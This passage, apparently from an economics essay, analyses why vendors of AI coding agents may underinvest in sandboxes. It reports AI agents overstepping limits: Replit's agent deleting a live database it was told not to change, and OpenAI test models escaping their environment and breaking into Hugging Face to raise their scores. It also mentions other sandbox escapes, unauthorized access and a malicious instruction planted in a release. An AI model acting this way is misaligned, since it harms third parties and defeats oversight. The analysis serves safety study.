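Researchers have started to measure the benefits and drawbacks of safeguards. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with a security mechanism on and off, holding other settings fixed, and records the changes in attack success and useful work. This comparison estimates how much a safeguard helps once an attack is under way, but not how often attacks happen outside the laboratory. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that under enforced restrictions, some models completed fewer tasks, some used more tokens (the units of text that determine the bill), and some did both. A sandbox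 that has little effect on one model may therefore make another less useful or more expensive to run.

*AgentGuard* (2026) reports both the benefits and the drawbacks of one safeguard, guardrails derived from an agent's past failures. On 100 coding tasks, the guardrails cut the rate of abnormal runs by 61.4%. The average cost of a run rose from $0.158 to $0.162, and the average time from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds. Counting only the computing bill, the guardrails are worthwhile if abnormal behavior costs more than about two-thirds of a cent per run on average. If a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour waits the extra 3.7 seconds, the break-even point rises to about eleven cents. These guardrails steer the agent rather than confine it, so the figures can't be applied to a sandbox, but the same comparison would work for one.

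The losses are the hardest part to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an organization that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't know what its controls are worth. A vendor could learn more by turning the sandbox on for a random half of its new users, comparing harmful incidents and failed commands between the two groups, and counting how many people switch it off. Serious incidents are presumably rare, and a theft of keys may go unnoticed for months, so the benefits would take much longer to show up than the drawbacks.

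OpenAI's decision to turn on Codex's sandbox by default is weaker evidence of underinvestment. It shows that one large vendor found the friction bearable, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic invests too little, since OpenAI might be imposing too much friction.

### The case for waiting

A vendor might also spend little at first because it doesn't yet know what to spend on. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model a defender who faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defense. The attacker uses whichever attack is cheapest, and the defender has only a rough idea which one that is.

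With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once buys 12 defenses and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add more later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but gets a better return on security spending, 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because less of the money goes to stopping attacks that never come. With much greater uncertainty, the defender who can invest only once buys nothing, while the one who can add more later starts with 7.

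British banks had a similar experience when they introduced PINs for card payments. They correctly expected fraud in shops to fall, but did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card.

In early 2025, vendors of coding agents had little experience of what agents would do on real laptops, and some early efforts went wrong. Anthropic relied on approval prompts that users mostly accepted, and OpenAI redesigned its first Windows sandbox. A bigger early budget might have funded more of the wrong controls. Choi gives another reason for a temporary gap. If restructuring controls becomes more expensive the faster and further a firm takes it, the firm may sensibly leave some of it undone, which Choi calls "rational security debt".

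But a vendor can learn before there are real victims. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) treats security work before release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs. Anthropic, for example, learned a clear lesson from an internal exercise with a malicious prompt.

Sandboxes also fit Böhme and Moore's model poorly, because one boundary protects against several threats, from an agent's own mistakes to malicious packages. A vendor that doesn't know which threat will be worst can still be fairly confident that the boundary will be useful. The model assumes modest losses of $25,000 per attack on an asset worth $1 million. Learning from attacks is much less attractive if one of them could expose a company's customer database.

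The case for waiting is a better defense of Claude Code's first eight months without a sandbox than of leaving the sandbox off by default a year after its release. By then Anthropic had built the sandbox and knew the main threats, so waiting could no longer keep it from building the wrong thing. The better defense of the current default is that a sandbox interrupts too much useful work.

The defender in Böhme and Moore's model also bears the cost of every attack it waits for, so it has good reason not to wait too long. They note that the model ignores the costs of insecurity to the public, which may call for a policy response. A coding-tool vendor can learn from breaches on its customers' machines while bearing only a fraction of the damage. Some delay may be efficient, but such a vendor will tend to delay too long.

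## Losses that fall on other people

A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream who didn't buy its goods or have a say in how it made them. Economists call this an external cost. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. A loss caused by a coding agent is external if it falls on someone who didn't sell, buy or use the tool.

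### Who bears the loss

An uncontained agent can harm:

- **The user, or the employer who chose the tool.** They may lose files, keys or a week of work.
- **Connected firms.** A contractor's agent may be able to reach a client's database, for example, or code that two companies share.
- **Strangers.** If an agent leaks the token that lets a developer publish a package, an attacker can send malware to everyone who installs it.

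The customer's loss isn't external, because the customer chose the tool and can pay more for a safer one or stop paying for a dangerous one. Connected firms and strangers have no such dealings with the vendor. A connected firm has some leverage, since it often has a contract with the customer and can insist on a sandbox, but a stranger usually doesn't know the agent exists.

A single accident can harm a developer's employer, the companies it works with and its customers. For example, if an agent fixing a billing test leaks a cloud key, the employer could have to rebuild its servers, its payment company could have to check its own systems, and shoppers' addresses could be stolen and sold.

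### The argument for underinvestment

The argument that external costs lead vendors to spend too little on containment has five premises:

1. Uncontained agents harm people who neither bought nor use them.
2. Better containment would prevent some of this harm for less than the harm costs.
3. Little of the harm comes back to the vendor through lawsuits or lost business.
4. Customers won't pay the vendor extra to protect outsiders.
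5. Outsiders can't pay the vendor to protect them either.

If all five are true, the vendor has no good commercial reason to prevent the harm, even when prevention is cheap.

The last premise is the most likely to be true. Many people will install a poisoned package next year, but they don't know who they are, so they can't pool their money to buy a sandbox for someone else's laptop. The second premise is hard to check because nobody has published the necessary measurements. The third depends partly on contracts and the law, which a later section examines.

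Anderson and Moore describe a point the economist Hal Varian made about antivirus software in 2000. A typical virus at the time used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A sensible consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else.

The comparison with coding agents is imperfect because the same sandbox often protects both the customer and outsiders. A developer who buys a sandbox to keep an agent away from their cloud keys also protects the people whose data those keys unlock. The fourth premise therefore applies mainly to protection that outsiders need and the customer doesn't.

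### Free riding on other people's care

Firms that depend on the same software may each hope that another will look after it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this by giving each party a value v for a working system and a cost c for each unit of effort. If P is the probability that the system works and P′ is the increase in P from one more unit of effort, a party acting alone adds effort until vP′ = c. The best outcome for the group counts everyone's values, so if effort costs everyone the same, it requires (v₁ + v₂ + …)P′ = c.

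Suppose ten firms rely on one shared package, and a compromise would cost each of them $100,000. Each unit of security effort costs $10,000, and x units from all the firms together reduce the probability of a compromise to e^(−x). A firm that considered only its own losses would spend about $23,000, reducing the probability to 10%. None of the other firms would then gain by adding more. If the firms considered their combined losses, they would spend about $46,000 in total and reduce the probability to 1%. The extra $23,000 would save them $90,000 in expected losses.

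Here the firms' efforts add up, but in other systems security depends on whoever is least careful. If five maintainers can each publish a package, an attacker needs only one of them to run a badly contained agent. Varian finds that when the parties are identical, they need not underinvest, because anyone who slacks lowers their own security along with everyone else's. When they differ, the party with the least to gain per dollar of effort sets the level of security for all. A volunteer maintainer might have little to lose from a compromise that would cost the package's users millions.

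Adding people to a project makes it safer when their efforts add up, but less safe when the result depends on the least careful person. A popular package with many maintainers is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a few when a single careless maintainer can cause the accident.

### Two firms that share a risk

Containment may also be worth less to a firm when its neighbors have none. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) develops a model of this problem for airlines, which can screen their own passengers' luggage but may still receive a bomb in a bag from another airline.

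The same model can describe two software firms that have access to each other's systems and use coding agents. The following figures are illustrative:

- An uncontained agent gives a firm a 20% chance of a breach that costs it $1 million.
- It also creates a 10% chance that a breach passes to the other firm and costs that firm $1 million.
- Containment costs each firm $190,000 and removes both risks at their source, but doesn't protect a firm from a breach that arrives from its neighbor.
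- A firm can suffer the loss only once.

| | Firm B contains its agents | Firm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A contains its agents** | A: $190,000; B: $190,000 | A: $290,000; B: $200,000 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | A: $200,000; B: $290,000 | A: $280,000; B: $280,000 |

The table shows each firm's spending plus its expected loss. If B contains its agents, containment lowers A's total from $200,000 to $190,000. If B doesn't, containment raises A's total from $280,000 to $290,000. The $280,000 is A's own expected loss of $200,000 plus $80,000 for the 10% risk from B in the 80% of cases where A hasn't already suffered the loss.

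Containment saves firm A $200,000 if firm B also contains its agents, but only $180,000 if B doesn't, because B's breach might have ruined A anyway. Since containment costs more than $180,000 and less than $200,000, it is stable for both firms to contain their agents or for neither to, although each firm is $90,000 worse off if neither does.

What happens depends on the price of containment:

- Below $180,000, each firm contains its agents whatever the other does.
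- Between $180,000 and $200,000, each firm contains if it expects the other to.
- Between $200,000 and $280,000, neither contains, though both would be better off if both did.
- Above $280,000, neither contains, and that is the cheapest outcome.

A believable promise from B is enough to persuade A at $190,000, but not at $250,000, because each firm would then save money by breaking its promise. In *You Only Die Once* (2003), Heal and Kunreuther extend the analysis to firms that differ from one another and work out when a change by some of them leads the rest to change too.

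The problem can get much worse in a computer network, where one unprotected machine may endanger all the others. With the same probabilities, the most a firm would pay for its own containment falls to about $70,000 if it has ten uncontained neighbors and to about $1,000 if it has fifty. With fifty, a breach from somewhere else is nearly certain, so the firm gains little by preventing one of its own.

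Two of the assumptions probably exaggerate this effect for coding agents. If a firm can suffer the loss more than once, and a second breach costs as much as the first, containment saves the firm $200,000 whatever its neighbor does. The firm still doesn't bear the harm it causes its neighbor, but one firm's lack of containment no longer reduces the other's incentive to invest in it.

Containment can also protect a firm from trouble that starts elsewhere. A sandbox confines a malicious package even if another firm's carelessness let the malware into the package. In that case, containment is more like a vaccine, which Kunreuther and Heal treat separately because getting vaccinated is most worthwhile when few other people have done it. Some firms would contain their agents and the rest would free ride. The airline example fits better when another firm holds a key to the first firm's database,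 because a sandbox on the first firm's laptops can't stop someone from using that key.

In this model, the firms that use agents make the decisions, but they affect the vendor through what they will pay for. A vendor that supplies both firms could do better than either firm alone by containing both firms' agents and charging for the joint benefit. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering everyone would reward each customer for the losses it spares the others, because the insurer pays for all of them. The vendor doesn't pay those losses, and it has no way to charge strangers who also benefit from containment.

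### The incident record

The known incidents include losses of all these kinds, but an uncontained agent wasn't always the main cause.

| Incident | Who bore the main loss |
|---|---|
| Replit deletes a database, July 2025 | The customer |
| Tampered Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Nobody, according to Amazon |
| Nx package compromise, August 2025 | Developers who installed the package, and their employers |
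| Unauthorized Cline release, February 2026 | People who installed it |
| Codex customer's complaint about a destroyed server | The customer |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, a stranger to the test |

Replit runs coding projects on its own servers. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product and had told the agent to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand companies, but Lemkin restored it. The loss fell on Lemkin, but Replit bore some of it within days, when its chief executive apologized, offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

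In the same month, an outsider got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon said that the instruction failed to run and that no customer lost anything. If it had worked, the customers who installed the release would have been the first to suffer losses.

The Nx attack did more damage to outsiders. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software. The malware stole credentials from more than a thousand developers and posted them publicly, which exposed their employers too. It also used AI coding agents on some victims' machines to search for secrets. But these agents hadn't caused the original compromise, and the malware could steal credentials without them, so better containment would have prevented only part of the loss. Some of the victims were also customers of the agents'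 vendors.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, fits the external-cost argument more closely. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorized version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times before the maintainers withdrew it. It installed a program they hadn't asked for, but apparently did little other harm. A security researcher had warned that an AI agent handling Cline's bug reports could expose the project's publishing credentials. The people who installed the bad version had no say in how much access that agent had.

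### What Hugging Face paid for

The largest known loss to an outsider came from OpenAI's testing. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would raise their scores. The AI research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

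Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside investigators. It found no tampering with its public models and checked that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review their recent account activity. This takes each person little time, but it adds up across many users. If 100,000 people spent five minutes each, they would lose more than 8,000 hours in total, and probably none of them would seek compensation from OpenAI.

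When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, and if it hadn't, Hugging Face might never have found out. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to come forward, because the new disclosure laws in California and New York apply only when an incident could kill or badly hurt over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

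*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported by early August that the incident was costing OpenAI itself millions. It is unclear whether the victims lost more or less than that. Such publicity also depends on a famous company and an unusual story. A developer's agent that leaks a small supplier's key is unlikely to make the news.

The case is limited evidence of how well vendors contain the coding tools they sell. No customer was involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal Codex platform, while models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default. The incident shows that the first premise is true of AI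 agents in general, but it is weaker evidence of poor incentives, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the models and failed.

Booth mentions other escapes in 2026, including an OpenAI deployment that got out of its sandbox and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access and emailed a researcher. These were also internal deployments, so they add little evidence about ordinary customers.

### Model providers and the firms that buy from them

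A company can also underinvest in safety that benefits its own customers. In Tsoy's analysis, a model provider may do this when its fees capture only part of the benefit. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each of several firms that build products on its AI model. The firms add their own safety work and compete for consumers.

Each firm's cost per unit of output is

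a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety investment and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose work helps a particular firm less than work tailored to that firm. The second term is the cost of accidents that more safety work could prevent, and β determines how fast it shrinks. The provider's investment benefits every firm, while a firm's own investment benefits only that firm.

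The firms tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. When one firm reduces its accident costs, it can undercut its rivals and take some of their customers. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing because the rivals lose them.

In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in a firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry, where m is the number of firms and γ measures how interchangeable their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is also 1, the firms aim for a level of safety 53% above the one that maximizes industry profit. Consumers also benefit from lower costs, so the extra safety isn't necessarily wasteful. With the same numbers, the firms fall about 3% short of the level that maximizes the sum of profits and consumer benefits.

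Suppose the provider charges by subscription, its fees capture half of each firm's gain from using the model, and ρ is 0.5. If the firms also invest for themselves, the provider invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the whole group. In the five-firm example, charging by the token, as model providers often do, reduces that share to about 18%.

The provider doesn't always invest too little in safety. If it does so much safety work that the firms stop doing their own, competition between them increases what they will pay for a safer model. In the subscription example, that would push the provider's investment slightly above the level that maximizes industry profit.

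Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for some of the accident costs that the firms now bear. The provider raises its fees to match, and nobody changes their investment. But new liability for harm that neither side was paying for does increase safety investment if more safety work can prevent most of that harm. So moving a loss between a coding agent vendor and its customer may change only the price, while making either of them pay for harm to other people gives them a reason to prevent it.

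Even then, making products safer can lead to more accidents of the kind that safety spending doesn't prevent. When Tsoy includes harm to consumers, the best level of safety investment can fall, because a safer model is cheaper to use and firms use it more, which increases the number of these accidents. Similarly, a sandbox might encourage developers to give agents many more jobs, including some that go wrong in ways the sandbox can't prevent.

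In the coding market, training a model to resist prompt injection resembles the provider's investment, since it helps every tool that uses the model, while a sandbox resembles a firm's own investment. Recent Claude models resisted nearly every attack in the Trajectory Labs test even without permission checks, but several vendors took months to ship a sandbox or left it off. This looks more like the opposite of what Tsoy's results would suggest, which is too little of the training and vigorous competition over sandboxes.

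One likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools as well as models, so they keep more of the benefit from a safer model. Another is that the firms in Tsoy's paper bear the losses from their own accidents. A coding-tool vendor may not, which would give it much less reason to compete on preventing them. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic accidents and treats safety as something firms improve by collecting training data, so the percentages can't be applied to a sandbox.

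### How much of the gap external costs explain

Replit's customer and the Codex customer whose server was destroyed both bore the losses themselves. If most losses fall on the customer in this way, losses to other people can't be the main reason containment is weak, because customers would want protection and vendors could charge for it.

Losses that fall on other people would cause only a little underinvestment if the vendor's customers suffered half of all losses, understood the risk and paid for protection accordingly. The vendor would then have about the same incentive as one that bore half of the loss itself, which brought total costs to within 7% of the minimum in the earlier worked example.

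The incident record probably overstates the share of losses that falls on customers. A developer who loses a database notices at once and knows which tool was running, but someone whose password leaks through a supplier's laptop may find out months later, or never, and has no way to trace the leak to an agent. The worst external losses may also be rare. A single poisoned package could do more harm than thousands of deleted folders, so it is hard to estimate the average loss from a short list of incidents.

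Vendors' default settings don't fit very well with the idea that external costs are the main problem. If they were, vendors would protect their customers well and neglect everyone else. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, which leaves customers' own files exposed as well as other people. Codex blocks network access by default, which protects strangers, but its commands can read most of the customer's disk. This evidence isn't clear-cut, because blocking the network also keeps thieves from sending out the customer's data.

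Losses that fall on other people are a good explanation for missing protections that would mainly help outsiders, such as limits on what an agent can publish, but a poor one for a vendor leaving its own customers exposed. Lemkin, a Replit customer, had good reason to want a live database that the agent couldn't delete, but he apparently didn't learn that Replit lacked this protection until the agent had deleted his database.

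## Buyers cannot see how well a tool is contained

Other buyers of coding tools often can't do much better than Lemkin, because a sound sandbox and one with a hole in it look the same in ordinary use. Economists have a standard account of what goes wrong in markets like this.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why good used cars are hard to sell. Anderson illustrates the idea with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks both kinds are equally likely will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so every car on offer is a lemon. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

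Anderson argued that bad security products tend to drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012) explains that any vendor can claim its software is secure, and buyers who can't tell whether it is refuse to pay extra, so vendors invest in marketing rather than engineering. For example, NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) names the company's own product, OpenShell. That may be true, but a company with a worse product could make the same claim.

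### Hidden type and hidden action

Anderson and Moore sort many security problems into hidden information and hidden action, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). With hidden information, also called hidden type, the seller knows something about the product that the buyer doesn't, such as that a car is a lemon. With hidden action, the seller does something the buyer can't observe, such as putting in less effort after making a promise.

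A sandbox is mostly a case of hidden action, because the vendor decides how good to make it and has to keep deciding as new features give the agent new ways to act, operating systems change, and researchers report flaws that need fixing. A vendor could sell a well-contained tool in January and move the engineers to another project in February. A used car, by contrast, is mostly a case of hidden type, since it is already good or bad when the owner decides to sell it. Sandboxes involve some hidden type too, because some vendors have better security engineers or started with a design that is easier to defend.

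A mechanic's inspection before the sale can settle whether a car is sound, but inspecting a sandbox reveals little about how well the vendor will maintain it next year. An effective remedy therefore has to make the vendor expect to lose something if it stops maintaining the sandbox.

### When containment pays

Suppose containment costs a vendor $8 per seat (one user's subscription) and is worth $15 to the buyer. Containment would create $7 of value per seat. But if buyers can't tell the tools apart and believe that half of them are contained, they will pay only $7.50 extra for any tool. A vendor that spends $8 to earn $7.50 will stop containing its tool, and as more vendors stop, the extra amount buyers will pay falls toward zero.

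Now suppose that a vendor that claims containment earns the full $15 premium, but if the claim is false, someone exposes it to buyers with probability d and the vendor loses the premium.

- A vendor that contains its agent keeps 15 − 8 = $7 per seat.
- A vendor that makes the claim and does nothing expects 15(1 − d).

A vendor earns more by containing the agent than by falsely claiming to when 7 > 15(1 − d), so d, the probability that researchers expose a false claim, must exceed 8/15, or about 53%. If researchers expose only one false claim in five, the dishonest vendor expects $12 and the honest one gets $7. Buyers who work this out won't pay the premium, so no vendor builds the containment, even though buyers and vendors would both gain from it.

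The threshold is lower if exposure costs the vendor more than the premium. If the customer also cancels a subscription that earned the vendor another $25 in profit, containment pays once d exceeds 8/40, or 20%. A vendor with loyal, profitable customers therefore has more reason to be honest than one that expects to lose its customers soon anyway.

Careful vendors' tools also have flaws, and buyers often can't tell a flaw caused by neglect from one that a careful team missed. If a careful vendor loses the premium with probability h, containment pays only when d − h exceeds 53 percentage points. So testing gives vendors a reason to improve only if it exposes bad products much more often than good ones, and a test that finds flaws in every product gives them none.

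### Grigg's objection: sellers may not know either

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers of security usually don't know how good their product is, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model. Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily check that it prevents burglaries. A burglar hired to test the alarm might be incompetent or dishonest, and a real one will look for whatever the test missed. Grigg quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who imagined a box with a light that goes off whenever there is a unicorn in the room, and asked how anybody would show that it works.

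Grigg sorts markets by who is well informed:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | "Lemons", such as used cars |
| **Seller doesn't know** | "Limes", such as insurance, where customers know their own risks best | "Silver bullets", such as security |

An argument in Anderson's own paper supports Grigg's view. Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which would take roughly ten times as many hours.) Even a very diligent vendor might therefore not know about the bug an attacker has found.

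If nobody can judge quality, Grigg expects buyers to choose products mainly to avoid blame. A company that suffers a breach while using the same safeguards as everyone else is hard to criticize, so firms settle on a shared list of "best practices". The list changes slowly because a firm that departs from it, even to try something better, takes the blame for any breach.

Vendors of coding agents copy one another. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work) word for word. By October 2026 Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a sandbox, so a buyer who only requires that a tool have one can choose any of them. But their defaults differ, which is evidence that the vendors don't copy one another in everything.

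Grigg admits that sellers' ignorance is a conjecture. Grigg's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, discusses a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers stay ignorant even after the purchase, whereas the owner of a lemon soon finds out. The survey doesn't show what the sellers knew. Grigg proposes checking whether suppliers' claims are correlated with their customers' incidents. For coding agents, that would require incident counts for each tool, which vendors don't publish.

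Vendors of coding agents seem to know only partly how well their tools are contained. Anthropic knows that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox fails to start, and it knows how many of its users bypass permission checks, but it can't know about flaws that nobody has found. The lemons model therefore fits vendors' choices about coverage and maintenance, while Grigg's model fits undiscovered flaws.

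### Herley's objection: nobody can confirm security

Even if vendors were honest and well informed, no one could confirm that a product is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a successful attack shows a product is insecure, but no period of safe use shows that it is secure, because an attack might come tomorrow. A claim that a product is insecure therefore can't be refuted. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove that the password was good enough.

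A buyer can therefore learn that a sandbox is bad, but can only infer that it is good from failed attempts to break it. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and how hard they tried.

Herley's argument is also a problem for critics who accuse vendors of underinvesting. No evidence could refute the statement "without a sandbox you are not secure". If people accept statements like that, the list of supposedly necessary safeguards can grow but never shrink, and some of the money spent on them will be wasted.

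A claim that a safeguard reduces harm is better, because someone can test it by comparing people who have the safeguard with people who don't. But the test may need a very large number of people. Suppose one developer in 1,000 loses keys through an agent each year, and a sandbox halves that rate. A year-long trial would need about 47,000 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer with 500 developers will never learn this from experience. A large vendor has enough users to run the trial, so it is partly choosing not to know how much its sandbox helps.

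Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. Sandboxes suit this approach fairly well. A buyer can check a specific claim, such as "commands cannot write outside the project folder", in a few minutes with a harmless file. Passing the check shows that the sandbox works in that case, but an attacker may still find a case the buyer didn't try.

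### What buyers can find out

Vendors' manuals are more informative than the lemons model would suggest. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) used them to compare Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as of October 8, 2026. For instance, Cursor's sandbox stayed on in the recommended mode and blocked network access except to common package sources.

Vendors also admit weaknesses in their manuals. Cursor warns that its permission classifier is not a security boundary, and GitHub states that Copilot's sandboxed commands run in neither a virtual machine nor a container. These admissions are believable because they make the products look worse. Cornelißen adds that Copilot's network limits on Windows depend on programs respecting certain settings, which resembles the weakness that led OpenAI to redesign its first Windows sandbox. But a buyer has to read several manuals to find these details,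 and a manual describes what a sandbox is meant to block, which may differ from what it actually blocks.

Published code lets outsiders check the difference. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, and Copilot's sandbox is built on an openly licensed layer from Microsoft. Anthropic has published the code of its sandbox, but not of Claude Code as a whole, so Barbaste and colleagues had to study Claude Code from a snapshot in circulation. Few buyers will read this code, but they benefit if specialists do.

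Specialists' summaries can still mislead. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of source code, lists Gemini CLI among the agents with no isolation, although Google has offered an optional sandbox since the tool's launch. The entry reasonably describes the default, but a reader might conclude that no sandbox exists.

Different comparisons can also favor different products. In tests for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Cursor did worse than Claude Code at protecting sensitive files, but a buyer who looked only at sandbox defaults would have ranked Cursor higher. The same study rates each tool on six security features and marks one of them "unknown" for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

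*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the isolation engines underneath sandboxes, including how much attackers can target, how much information leaks and how quickly developers release fixes. Some of these properties are easy to count, so buyers may mistake a strong engine for a secure tool, even though the engine doesn't help if the vendor leaves it switched off. Grigg quotes a similar warning by the cryptographer Matt Blaze that cryptology is dangerous because "you can almost measure it", which tempts people to treat the strength of a cipher as the security of a whole system.

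Buyers who distrust a built-in sandbox can add another. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares four add-on products, including OpenShell. An add-on lets developers choose the agent and the containment separately, but they then have to judge the add-on's quality.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. Sandboxing or virtual machines were documented for nine agents, and no internal safety results were disclosed for 25.

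The coding agents in the Index did better than most. Codex was one of only three products with documented third-party testing, and Claude Code was the only one with information in all eight safety fields, even though its sandbox was off by default at the time. The Index measures how much a company discloses, so a product with a weak default can still do well in it.

The researchers excluded products that only do coding, such as GitHub Copilot. They used only public information and ran no experimental tests, so "none found" in the Index may mean that the safeguard is missing or that the vendor has not described it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports a complaint that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on top. Containment is a property of the agent, so a long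 safety report on the model may not mention it.

### How vendors responded in July 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security reported seven weaknesses in the boundaries of four leading tools, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, including one that affected three of the four. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the vendors' responses:

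- **Cursor** patched a flaw in version 3.0.0, and the flaw received a number in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.
- **OpenAI** fixed a flaw in Codex and paid a bounty, a reward for reporting it.
- **Google** accepted that both findings about Antigravity were valid, lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit, and did not patch them. It called one of the reports "of exceptional quality".

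The catalog entry is the most useful of these responses for a buyer, because a company can look it up and check whether its developers have the fixed version. A bounty mainly encourages researchers to report the next flaw.

Google's decision could be sensible, because fixing every obscure flaw would cost a vendor more than the fixes were worth. But Pillar disputed that the flaws were hard to exploit, and most buyers cannot judge who is right. Google knows its product better than buyers do, and it saves money if it concludes that the flaws are hard to exploit.

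The shared weakness supports Grigg's argument, because if Cursor, OpenAI and Google all shipped it, probably none of them had noticed it. After the report, the vendors knew about the flaws and had to decide how much effort to put into fixing them, so the problem became closer to hidden action.

Press coverage did not necessarily reward the vendors that responded well. The headline of *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) named no vendor and described the tools as less secure "than they claim to be". Someone who read only the headline would think worse of all of them equally.

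This kind of research was even less of a risk for vendors without a sandbox, because researchers can't report flaws in a sandbox that doesn't exist. Copilot's local sandbox, for example, was not yet generally available in July. A buyer who counted published sandbox flaws would rank a tool with no sandbox above Codex.

### Whether vendors' own tests are credible

Grigg draws on the economist Michael Spence, who asked how employers choose between applicants whose ability they can't observe. A degree can be informative even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. More generally, a signal works when it is harder or more expensive for a bad seller to send than for a good one.

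Most test results published by vendors are weak signals of how well a tool is contained, because the vendor chooses the test and decides whether to publish the result. Hiring an outside evaluator helps only partly. The Trajectory Labs test, for example, left Claude Code's classifier almost nothing to catch, so a vendor with a much worse classifier could probably have reported the same score.

Anthropic's unflattering results are more persuasive than its flattering ones, because a company looking for good publicity would not have chosen to report its classifier's misses or the internal exercise in which its agent sent out credentials. Its controlled study of human approvals supported the product Anthropic was promoting, so that study needs replication more. None of these results measures how well Claude Code's sandbox contains the agent.

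A bounty can be a better signal because it costs more for a vendor with a worse sandbox. Suppose two vendors each offer $10,000 for every flaw found in their sandboxes. If researchers can find 40 flaws in the poor sandbox and four in the good one, the offer costs the careless vendor $400,000 and the careful one $40,000. But the vendor decides which reports qualify and how serious they are, so a program that looks generous can be cheap to run. The AI Agent Index found bounty or disclosure programs for 18 of its 30 agents, so just having one doesn't set a vendor apart. Certificates from independent testers could also be signals if they were harder to get for bad products.

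Buyers can't inspect some parts of a sandbox, which helps to explain why vendors might neglect those parts. It doesn't explain well why vendors leave the sandbox off by default, because a buyer can check the default in the manual in a minute. If buyers wanted containment and lacked only information, vendors would have a strong reason to get the visible parts right first. Anthropic and GitHub evidently feel little pressure to do so, which suggests that many buyers either don't look at the default or don't mind it.

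## Who pays when an agent does damage

When an agent does damage, vendors' contracts currently leave nearly all of the loss with the customer, and people who have no contract with the vendor would struggle to win in court. A vendor that had to pay for the damage would have a reason to contain its agent even if buyers didn't ask. Buyers might also look more closely at a tool's default settings if they knew how little they could recover after an accident.

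### One deleted database

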